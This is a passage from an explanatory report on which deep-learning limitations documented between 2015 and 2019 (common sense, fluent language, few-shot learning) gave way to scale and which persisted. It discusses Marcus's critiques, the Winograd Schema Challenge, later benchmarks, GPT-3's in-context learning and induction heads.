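# Which deep-learning limitations documented in 2015–2019 gave way to scale, and which persisted

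## Which limitations were documented, and what counts as overcoming one?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program called a neural network learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. It became the best-known technique in AI after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it to set a record on ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Within a few years, deep learning had also improved speech recognition and translation, and it had begun to draw criticism.

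Between 2015 and 2019, researchers published many tests, and several lists, of things that neural networks could not do. The networks lacked common sense, needed enormous numbers of examples, mistook slightly altered pictures for something else entirely and performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions. Robots that relied on them handled objects clumsily. Developers have since trained models with vastly more data and computing power, and the usual summary is that this solved the problems with language and common sense but not those with robustness and robotics. Whether that summary is right matters because people cite what AI still cannot do as evidence that much more powerful AI is a long way off.

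### Neural networks, training and scale

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths make up most of the network's parameters. Numbers representing pixels or words enter at one end, pass through layers of units and come out at the other end as an answer. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers in between. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) gives the standard example, in which an image of a handwritten digit goes in and a label such as "2" or "3" comes out.

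The connection strengths start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. The program compares each answer with the right one and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates whether strengthening or weakening each connection would reduce the loss, and the program adjusts each strength slightly in that direction. After enough rounds, the network gives good answers, at least on inputs that resemble its training examples. The ImageNet network of 2012 had 60 million parameters and learned from roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories.

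People had to label those photographs, but a language model needs no labels because the text already contains the next word it has to predict. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model makes these predictions over text gathered in bulk. A later stage usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and those that earn a reward become more likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many other methods in use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data.

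Scale means the amount of computation, data and parameters that goes into training a model. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives OpenAI's GPT-2 as a simple example. Its predecessor, GPT, took a month to pretrain on eight graphics chips. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, was trained on about ten times the data, and could write long coherent passages.

### What a falling loss leaves open

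A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. (Models work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers also report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. In this case it is 8, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely words.

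The scaling law is the finding that loss falls as a power of scale. In its simplest form, with *C* for computation and *a* and α for constants that researchers fit to their measurements,

$$L(C) \approx a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Similar formulas, with other constants, hold for data and for parameters, as long as neither of the other two quantities is in short supply. If α = 0.05, for example, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Each further 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase in computation. The loss cannot keep falling forever, because no one could predict text perfectly, and fuller versions of the formula add a constant for this minimum.

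Developers can thus forecast a model's loss before training it, but they cannot infer from the loss what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all the text, most of which is routine. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, describes overall accuracy as a weighted sum of many separate skills, with grammar as one small term, so the sum can improve smoothly while a single skill jumps. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a model learns arithmetic so well that its loss on those words drops from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.004, too little to notice on the curve. Multiple-choice tests add another jump, because a question counts as wrong until the model gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option, even if that probability has been rising all along.

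Loss is still informative about abilities, though. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed studying sudden abilities by pretraining loss instead of model size. They explain the jumps by thresholds, with performance on some tasks starting to climb only once the loss has dropped below a certain value. That makes loss a better guide than size, but someone has to train models past a threshold to find out where it lies. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki concedes much of this. The weaknesses of loss as a measure that Larsen, Lifland and Westover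 (2026) take from his post, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, include that its floor is unknown and that it is not connected to evaluations anyone could act on.

So in 2018, no one could have predicted from the scaling law alone whether larger models would acquire common sense, because the loss might have kept falling for years even if they did not.

### The lists

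Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a long-standing critic of neural networks, published ten concerns about deep learning in January 2018:

1. It is data hungry. Told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21, a person can use the word at once, while a network needs thousands of examples or more.
2. It is shallow and transfers poorly. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height.
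3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where the answer is not in the passage and the reader has to supply background knowledge.
5. It is opaque. Nobody can say in ordinary terms what one of its millions of parameters does.
6. It does not combine well with prior knowledge, such as Newton's laws.
7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation. Children's height and vocabulary rise together, but growing taller teaches nobody words.
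8. It presumes a stable world. Google Flu Trends predicted epidemics well for a while, then missed the peak of the 2013 season.
9. Its answers are good approximations that no one can fully trust. Image systems took yellow and black stripes for school buses.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because a system that works in one setting carries no guarantee for the next.

Marcus discussed common sense under his sixth concern rather than as a separate one. He gave questions such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and judged that deep learning had little to offer on them.

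Marcus attributed many of the ten limitations to the fact that networks interpolate between the examples they have seen and cannot extrapolate beyond them. In 1997 he had trained small networks to reproduce binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned these and handled other even numbers, but they failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network answered 14, because the last binary digit had been zero in every training example and the network kept producing zero. Marcus argued that twenty years of progress had not removed this limitation.

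In the same paper, Marcus conceded that with infinite data and infinite computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. If so, part of the disagreement was about how much data and computing power deep learning would need. A network that only interpolates between its training examples can still answer a very wide range of questions if those examples cover enough of the world. In 2018 nobody knew how much coverage was enough or whether anyone could afford it.

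Marcus was one of several critics. *Deep learning*, a March 2018 post on the blog Thinking Complete, discussed his worries alongside three other critiques of the time, including Judea Pearl's argument that systems that learn only associations cannot work out the effects of an action. The post still predicted that the next breakthroughs would come from neural networks, but described several of the objections as far from being overcome. Among cognitive scientists, Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that machines should have what people bring to learning: causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and the ability to assemble new ideas from familiar parts and to get better at learning itself.

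A longer list came from interviews that Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, held with 25 experts between 2019 and early 2020, each lasting between half an hour and an hour. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, reports that nine specialised in machine learning and five in other parts of computer science. The rest included three philosophers, two mathematicians, and people from psychology, animal cognition, neuroscience and engineering. Cremer picked people by discipline, seniority and sector to collect as many different arguments as possible, so the sample cannot show how common any view was. It also leaned towards people already familiar with the idea of human-level AI, most of them in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco area.

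The interviewees all answered with the same target in mind, a system that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. Cremer asked them what deep learning would never be able to do, and whether they saw limitations that others seemed to miss. Other questions depended on the interviewee's field, such as why nobody could yet automate writing the discussion section of a scientific paper.

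The answers yielded 40 limitations. Cremer and Whittlestone later recast them as milestones to serve as early warnings of transformative AI, their term for advances that could change society in large and hard-to-reverse ways. Their published table has 34 entries. Some, like grammar and reading comprehension, are easy to test, but others, like "conscious perception", are not. Testing the network can't settle interpretability either, because interpretability concerns what researchers can find out about the network. Several entries overlap because Cremer kept each expert's own wording.

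All 25 thought deep learning useful, but they disagreed about what it lacked. The optimists held that data and computing power had produced much of the progress so far, and that more of both might bring new skills, including reasoning and planning. Some of them found it plausible that the field already had every basic insight it needed. The pessimists thought essential ideas were missing. They expected each new ability to require a disproportionate amount of extra data, which would make scaling too inefficient even if it worked in principle. The two camps often interpreted the same facts differently. For example, optimists took networks' success on unseen test examples as a sign of real generalisation, while pessimists pointed out how closely those examples resembled the training data.

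This report judges by lists from 2015–2019 because anyone who starts from the present can support either camp by choosing the right example, such as a chatbot's fluent essay or a robot's dropped cup. Cremer's experts and Marcus named limitations before they could know the outcome, and anyone who scores a complete list has to include the inconvenient entries. The lists only partly prevent cherry-picking. Every item began as a failure, so a list can show improvement but will miss any weakness that appeared later. The wording is also vague, so "struggles with open-ended inference" could describe a system that fails nine times in ten or one time in fifty.

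### The rule

This report uses a fixed standard to limit that kind of argument. A limitation *gave way* if current models pass the original test, pass new versions of it, and rarely fail at the same thing in ordinary use. It *partly gave way* if they meet only some of these conditions, and *persisted* if they meet none.

The original test comes first because it is what the critic proposed. Marcus often gave an example but no test, and in those cases we use the closest test from the same years. Passing the original test is weak evidence by itself, since a test that has been online since 2018 may well be in a model's training data, answers included, a problem researchers call contamination. New questions of the same kind show whether a model has memorised the old ones. Ordinary use reveals failures that the test-writers did not think to check for. "Rarely" has no fixed threshold because the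 acceptable error rate depends on the use, and a rate that is harmless in film recommendations would be intolerable in a car.

A separate verdict gives the cause: larger pretraining, scale combined with other methods, or mainly something else. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it can be used to see how much progress has come from sources other than pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several OpenAI models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Lorica (2026),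 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models' capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the best such models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' private models.

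Pretraining still matters. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A lower loss does not prove that a developer used more scale, because better algorithms also reduce it, and Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computation than outsiders had assumed. The clearest evidence that larger pretraining overcame a limitation is a family of models that differ only in size, in which only the large ones pass the relevant test. Such families are scarce among the most capable systems, so it will often be less certain why a limitation gave way than whether it did.

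Suppose that in 2017 a researcher wrote 500 knitting patterns and asked neural networks how many stitches were on the needle after the last row, and the best network got 12% right. In 2026, a model gets 97%. It also gets 94% on 500 new patterns written by a second researcher, so it has not merely memorised the old ones. But knitters who rely on it report that it miscounts in about one long pattern in six. The model meets two of the three conditions, so the limitation partly gave way. Suppose also that the developer found that the model scored 60% straight after pretraining, compared with 15% for a smaller model trained in the same way, and that reinforcement learning on counting problems then raised the score to 97%. The improvement then came from scale combined with other methods.

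## Did language models acquire common sense?

Common sense is knowledge so widely shared that people rarely state it, for example that a large object won't fit in a small box, or that a student should be grateful to someone who pays their college fees. In 2015 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus opened a review of the subject with questions that people can answer without being taught. They asked whether Prince William or his baby son was taller, and whether a polyester shirt could be used to make a salad.

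Marcus repeated these questions in 2018, when he judged that deep learning had little to offer on common sense. As far as he knew, nobody had tried using it to answer them. Networks were good at classifying inputs, but these questions required knowledge from very different sources, so he expected machines to need entirely different tools in addition to deep learning.

Davis and Marcus offered only examples. The closest thing to a proper test from those years is the Winograd Schema Challenge.

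### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed the challenge in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. It consists of pairs of sentences such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

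"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and to the suitcase in the second, although the grammar is identical. Readers know that a thing won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small, so most of them understand both sentences correctly without noticing the ambiguity.

The pairing prevents most shortcuts from working. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" both times, so it is right once and wrong once. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue outside the changed word. Since the test uses one randomly picked sentence from each pair, such programs average 50%, the same as guessing.

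The only remaining clue is the changed word, and Levesque's rules excluded pairs in which it had an obvious link to one of the nouns. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" appear together so often that a program could answer by counting how often words occur together. Counting should not help with "large", which has no special link to trophies or suitcases.

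Good pairs were hard to write. Davis wrote most of the early collection himself, at a rate of three an hour, and the version researchers usually report results on has only 273 sentences. In most studies people score between 92% and 96% on sentences of this kind, although one group scored 86.5%.

Machines barely beat chance for years. Six systems entered the only contest, in 2016, which used pronoun questions from published writing because these were easier to collect, and the best of them got 58%. The company Nuance had offered $25,000 to anyone whose system matched human accuracy. It withdrew the prize in 2018 without a winner, as Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023), in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, recount. Scores on the 273 sentences then rose quickly:

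| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules, with knowledge gathered by searching | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language models built for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
| 2019 (May) | BERT, Google's language model, fine-tuned | 72.5% |
| 2019 (November) | RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, fine-tuned | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

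The system that scored 57.1% used no neural network and got about 156 answers right, some 20 more than guessing would give. RoBERTa scored 90.1% less than two years after Marcus's paper. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task, which came from WinoGrande, a much larger collection of similar sentences. A model therefore passed the main test of this limitation in 2019, within the period that produced the complaints, although the enormous models of the 2020s usually get the credit for overcoming it.

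One of the losing methods helps explain why pretraining worked. Arpit Sharma wrote a logic program that solved 84.2% of the sentences when a person translated them into its notation and supplied the background knowledge. When software did the translating, the program solved fewer than half. So the logic was adequate, and the hard part was getting from an ordinary sentence to the relevant facts. Pretraining on bulk text did this better than any of the hand-built systems, although Marcus had expected it to require different tools.

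### Whether passing took common sense

Kocijan and colleagues, including Marcus and Davis, accepted that machines had largely overcome the Winograd Schema Challenge but denied that this amounted to common sense. In their view, the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had never adequately tested commonsense reasoning. They wrote that it was a mistake to assume machines would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to just because people use it to do so.

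The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made the same point in an email to Davis in February 2011, before any machine had come close. He predicted that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one type of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. The objection therefore predates the machines' success, although it can look as if two long-standing critics changed their standard afterward.

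Trichelair and colleagues also found some direct evidence of shortcuts in 2018, as 37 of the 273 sentences broke the rule against word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. "Roof" goes with "repaired", so a program can choose the right answer without any knowledge of storms. These sentences could explain the early scores but not the later ones. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%, the same as the rule-based system of 2018. To reach 90.1%, RoBERTa must have got at least 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

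Elazar and colleagues went further in 2021, attributing the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover clues to the answers, and knowledge and reasoning that had leaked in from the training text. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. As Kocijan and colleagues note, the study covered only models with task-specific training, so it does not directly explain GPT-3's 88.3%. Leakage is also an odd objection if it includes general knowledge, because a model that has learned from its training text that big things don't fit into small ones has acquired some common sense, unlike a model that has only memorised the trophy sentence.

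Two other objections from Kocijan and colleagues are harder to answer from the scores. Models that chose the right noun often could not identify the correct explanation for it, and the sentences hardly touched some areas of everyday knowledge, such as ethics or needlework. They doubted that any set of short questions would be enough to test common sense, and suggested longer tasks with free-form answers or an examiner who questions the system interactively.

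They were right about the test. They also claimed that commonsense reasoning remained one of the major challenges facing AI. They based this on the systems of 2020 to 2022, which often gave nonsensical answers. Whether the claim still holds depends on how newer models do on newer questions.

### Harder tests from 2019

Researchers had already tried to repair the test in 2019 with WinoGrande. Paid workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, each starting from a random topic to avoid repetition. Sakaguchi and colleagues then used an automatic filter to remove sentences with giveaways. RoBERTa converted each sentence into a list of numbers, and many very simple programs, each trained on a different random portion of the data, predicted the answer from those numbers. A sentence that more than 75% of them got right probably contained a superficial clue and became a candidate for removal. Several rounds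 left 12,282 sentences, on which people scored 94% and RoBERTa 79.1%.

By 2021 a fine-tuned model called Unicorn had reached about 91%. The filtering had also done some damage, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no partner, so clues outside the changed word no longer cancelled out. Some sentences were also badly written. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths "were square", even though the tablecloths have already been described as square.

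HellaSwag, by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, tests whether a model can pick the real continuation of an everyday scene from four options. A language model generated the false options, and the researchers kept replacing those that a second model detected until the rest escaped detection. People still scored above 95%, while the best model of 2019 scored below 48%. In 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4.

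HellaSwag scores have risen sharply, but it is unclear what the rise measures. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of research on language models, Chizhov and colleagues found ungrammatical and misleading options in HellaSwag. Worse, models often chose the same answer when the researchers replaced the scene with irrelevant text. The cleaned version, GoldenSwag, keeps only about 1,500 of some 10,000 questions.

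Cleaning up the tests may not help much either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 openly available models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and two similar tests, one social and one physical, and then on revised versions of all four. Apart from a paraphrased WinoGrande, the revised tests ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. The models also did eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. After accounting for model size and scores on unrelated tests, the researchers found that commonsense scores consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight tasks. The scores helped most with tracking a character's false beliefs and judging whether a story is physically possible. The physical test was no better than the other tests at predicting performance on physical tasks, and the social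 test was no better at predicting performance on social ones.

Some of those tasks had only a few dozen questions, and the models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about how much common sense the best systems have. But it weakens the evidence from both the failures of 2019 and the later successes on WinoGrande and HellaSwag.

### Trick questions and easy questions

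SimpleBench, a more demanding test from the 2020s, was designed to catch models that answer from habit. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* says the questions cover space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording, and require only a high-school education. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, there are 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five attempts. Guessing would score about 17%, and the human average was 83.7%.

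Models scored poorly on SimpleBench at first. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 10.7%, well below what random guessing would achieve, presumably because the wrong options misled it. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard with 76.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists two scores above the human average as of September 8, 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, labels these figures unverified because it could not recheck the original page.

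It is safer to call this a tie than a win. The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so its margin of error is about five percentage points even if the nine were typical of people in general. They probably were not, since the project recruited only native English speakers with high-school mathematics. Still, the gap has closed, from more than 40 points at the time of o1-preview.

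Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, contains 544 prompts that should be too easy to get wrong, some in text and some with pictures. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

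The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across a whole family of prompts, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models tested scored 18.6%.

For the leading models, most of the drop that Kelly and colleagues present as a hidden lack of reliability comes from small error rates compounding over repeated prompts. If a model gets each prompt right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 0.97⁴ of the time, or about 89%. A person who gets one easy question in thirty wrong would score about 87% by the same rule. Consistency matters to anyone who wants to leave a system unattended, and a 3% error rate on trivial questions is a weakness, but it differs from having no common sense, which would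 produce a low score on the first attempt.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning when answering helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts steaming mugs has probably misread the picture and may still know what steam is.

### Memorised answers and strange mistakes

Models may have seen the questions before, which is a serious problem for the older tests. The Winograd sentences have been on the web since about 2011, and articles have quoted the trophy example hundreds of times, so high scores on those sentences today would add almost nothing to what researchers knew in 2020. Contamination is a much less plausible explanation for the results on Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues tested models that existed before they published the exam, and they have released only about a fifth of the prompts. The variations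 also penalise a model that repeats one memorised answer for all four.

A second objection is that models make mistakes no person would make. Davis argued in 2021 that AI was more likely to make mistakes about basic physical facts, such as what happens to a pot knocked off a counter, than about abstractions such as machine consciousness. Models that help to prove theorems still fail some of DeepMind's elementary prompts. Such strange mistakes are worrying because they suggest that the models' correct answers came from something other than understanding.

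How strange a model's mistake looks depends partly on how people answer the same question, and researchers have not always measured that well. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines an earlier finding that models trailed people in understanding very simple statements. It found that the original comparison had overestimated the people and underestimated the models. People and the weaker models had trouble with the same questions, which invited a reasonable inference beyond the text. Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, was close to perfect when the researchers scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answers.

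The evidence so far suggests that language models have overcome their lack of common sense about situations described in words. They reached roughly human accuracy on the original test by 2020 and have now done the same on new trick questions designed to expose them. The evidence is weakest for the condition about ordinary use, because none of these tests samples real conversations. The best substitute is the exam of easy questions, on which the leading models fail 2% to 4% of attempts, mostly on questions involving pictures. The limitation has partly given way for scenes that a model has to see. Physical skill is a separate matter, because a model can know that a trophy won't fit into a suitcase without being able to make a robot pack one.

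Larger pretraining was enough to raise scores on the Winograd sentences. Without any training on the task, GPT-2 scored 70.7% and GPT-3, which had a broadly similar design but more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored 88.3%.

Improvement on the trick questions required more than scale. GPT-4o, o1 and o3, OpenAI models with almost identical pretraining losses, scored 17.8%, 40.1% and 53.1% on SimpleBench, so the improvement must have come mainly from reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it taught the models to do before answering. GPT-4.5, which had a lower pretraining loss but no such reasoning training, scored 34.5%, about twice GPT-4o's score but well below o3's. The models' gains in common sense as a whole therefore came from scale combined with other methods.

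## Can models now use language fluently and learn from a few examples?

Working out what a pronoun refers to is only a small part of using language. In 2018 critics also doubted that neural networks could write coherently at length, master grammar, understand more than a passage states outright, or learn a new word from its definition. More training text could plausibly fix the first three problems. Learning a new word is different because it concerns how quickly a system learns, and it has turned out to involve several limitations that have had different outcomes.

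### Language in 2018

Programs of the time could translate a sentence or find a name in a paragraph, but their open-ended writing usually became incoherent within a few sentences. Marcus blamed the way networks handled sentence structure. In "the teenager who crossed the Atlantic set a record", one clause sits inside another, and a reader knows that the teenager set the record. Most networks treated a sentence as a flat string of words, so Marcus expected them to rely on poor substitutes for structure, such as a word's position.

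Networks had a related weakness in reading. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" contain the same words, and a system that cannot represent the difference cannot tell whether John is leaving Mary. Networks also struggled with questions that required combining information from several sentences.

Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction, such as the meaning of the invented word "schmister", from a verbal definition. Even seven-month-old babies could learn a simple abstract rule from two minutes of unlabelled examples.

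### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Researchers tracked progress by combining many language tests into a single score. Alex Wang and colleagues published GLUE in 2018, a set of nine tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another. People averaged about 87 points, and fine-tuned networks overtook them by the middle of 2019. That year Wang and colleagues replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tasks on which people averaged about 90. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that the best fine-tuned system had reached 89.0 by May 2020. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, less than three years after GLUE was published.

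These results barely addressed the complaint about data. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT-Large, the standard model for comparison, on 125,000 labelled SuperGLUE examples, and a stronger version of it on 630,000. A network trained on that many examples can also learn the quirks of a test. Brown and colleagues warned that human-level scores obtained this way might exaggerate how well a model could do the underlying task.

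### GPT-3 and fluent writing

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model learned from 300 billion tokens, which are word fragments averaging about 0.7 of a word. Apart from a few settings that have to change with size, the models differed only in size, so comparing them can show the effect of size alone.

To test the models' writing, Brown and colleagues gave them 25 headlines from a news website, along with three earlier articles as a guide to style. About 80 Americans per model then read a mixture of real and generated articles of around 200 words and judged which were real. Random guessing would be right half the time. Readers identified 86% of articles correctly when the generated ones came from a deliberately bad model, 76% when they came from the smallest GPT-3, and 52% when they came from the largest. They did no better on articles of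 about 500 words.

That result covers short news items, which have a predictable form. In longer pieces, GPT-3 still repeated itself, contradicted itself and eventually lost coherence. Its reading comprehension was uneven too. It scored within three points of people on questions about a conversation, but only about as well as the earliest pretrained models on a set of school English exams. On the hardest round of ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 scored 40%. Guessing would score 33%, and the smaller versions stayed close to that.

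Later models no longer have most of these weaknesses. People now routinely ask them for reports thousands of words long, and tend to complain about accuracy or blandness, seldom grammar. The steady effect of size on the news test suggests that larger pretraining was the main cause of this fluency. Later models also overcame the difficulty of reading beyond the text, as the SimpleBench scores indicate, but mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

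### Learning from the prompt

GPT-3 attracted more attention for something OpenAI had not trained it to do directly. It could often pick up a task from the text in front of it, an ability called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate English into French, and the item to work on.
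- **One-shot:** the prompt adds one worked example, such as an English word with its French translation.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt contains as many examples as will fit. For GPT-3, which could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, this usually meant between 10 and 100.

The model's parameters stay the same in all three cases, unlike in fine-tuning, which typically takes thousands of examples or more.

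The clearest results came from puzzles that Brown and colleagues made up because they were unlikely to appear in the training text. In one, the model saw a word whose letters had been moved round in a cycle, such as "lyinevitab", and had to restore it to "inevitably". These are the scores for four of the eight sizes:

| Parameters | Instruction only | One example | 100 examples | Gain from 100 examples |
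|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 4.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0% | 6.5% | 14.5% | 14.5 points |
| 13 billion | 2.6% | 15.1% | 27.7% | 25.1 points |
| 175 billion | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 34.2 points |

Hardly any model could do the puzzle from the instruction alone, so without examples, size added only three points. But larger models gained more from the same 100 examples. The puzzle is also harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives tokens, not letters, and has to infer how each token is spelled. None of the models could learn to reverse the letters of a word, and even the largest got fewer than one in 200 right.

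Examples could make a small model perform worse. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and Brown and colleagues presented the few-shot version as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The smallest model's score fell from 42.7% with no examples to 22.0% with a few, while the largest model's rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. Even the largest model did slightly worse with one example than with none, possibly because one was not enough to show the pattern.

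*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of AI progress, noted the same trend across 42 benchmarks, where few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy. On SuperGLUE, with 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, compared with 69.0 for the fine-tuned BERT-Large. It needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large overall. But GPT-3 was still 17 points behind the best fine-tuned system, and it scored 49.4% on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where random guessing would get 50%.

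It is less clear how much of this was learning. An example in a prompt can teach a model something new, or it can merely show which of its existing skills the user wants. Both are useful, but only new learning addresses Marcus's criticism. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not always tell which had happened. Nobody can learn French from a few dozen word pairs, so a model that translates after seeing them must have learned French during pretraining. Unscrambling words looks more like new learning, because the models failed almost completely without examples.

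### How a fixed network picks up a pattern

The best-studied explanation of in-context learning involves parts of the network called induction heads. GPT-3 and its successors are transformers, networks that contain many attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. It scores every earlier position for relevance and takes most of its information from the highest-scoring ones.

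Suppose a text contains the meaningless tokens "vor lim tas vor", and the model has to predict what comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers work together:

1. The first head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "lim" now also carries the information that "vor" came before it.
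2. At the second "vor", the induction head compares the current token with those records. The best match is at "lim", the token that followed "vor" last time.
3. The induction head copies "lim" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The same two heads predict [B] after any sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], even if A and B never appeared together in the training text. An induction head thus follows a rule in which A and B can stand for any tokens, and the network learns that rule from ordinary pretraining. This bears directly on Marcus's argument that people understand "schmister" because they can represent relations between variables, as in algebra, while networks only interpolate between familiar cases.

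Learning a task takes much more than copying, but Olsson and colleagues proposed that the same mechanism also works on approximate matches, so that a token similar to A leads the model to predict something similar to B. A list of worked examples could then guide the answer to a new case that resembles them. They found some heads in larger models that did both exact copying and more abstract matching.

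Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during a short period when the model also became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement also came sooner. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this ability. This is strong causal evidence for small models, but the evidence for large ones is mostly correlational, and something else that develops at the same time could be responsible. The researchers also measured in-context learning broadly, by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. A model can improve on that measure without being able to learn a puzzle from examples.

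### The schmister test as a prompt

Marcus's example is easy to turn into a prompt:

> A schmister is a sister who is older than 10 and younger than 21. Ana has three sisters. Bea is 8, Carla is 15 and Dina is 24. Which of them are Ana's schmisters?

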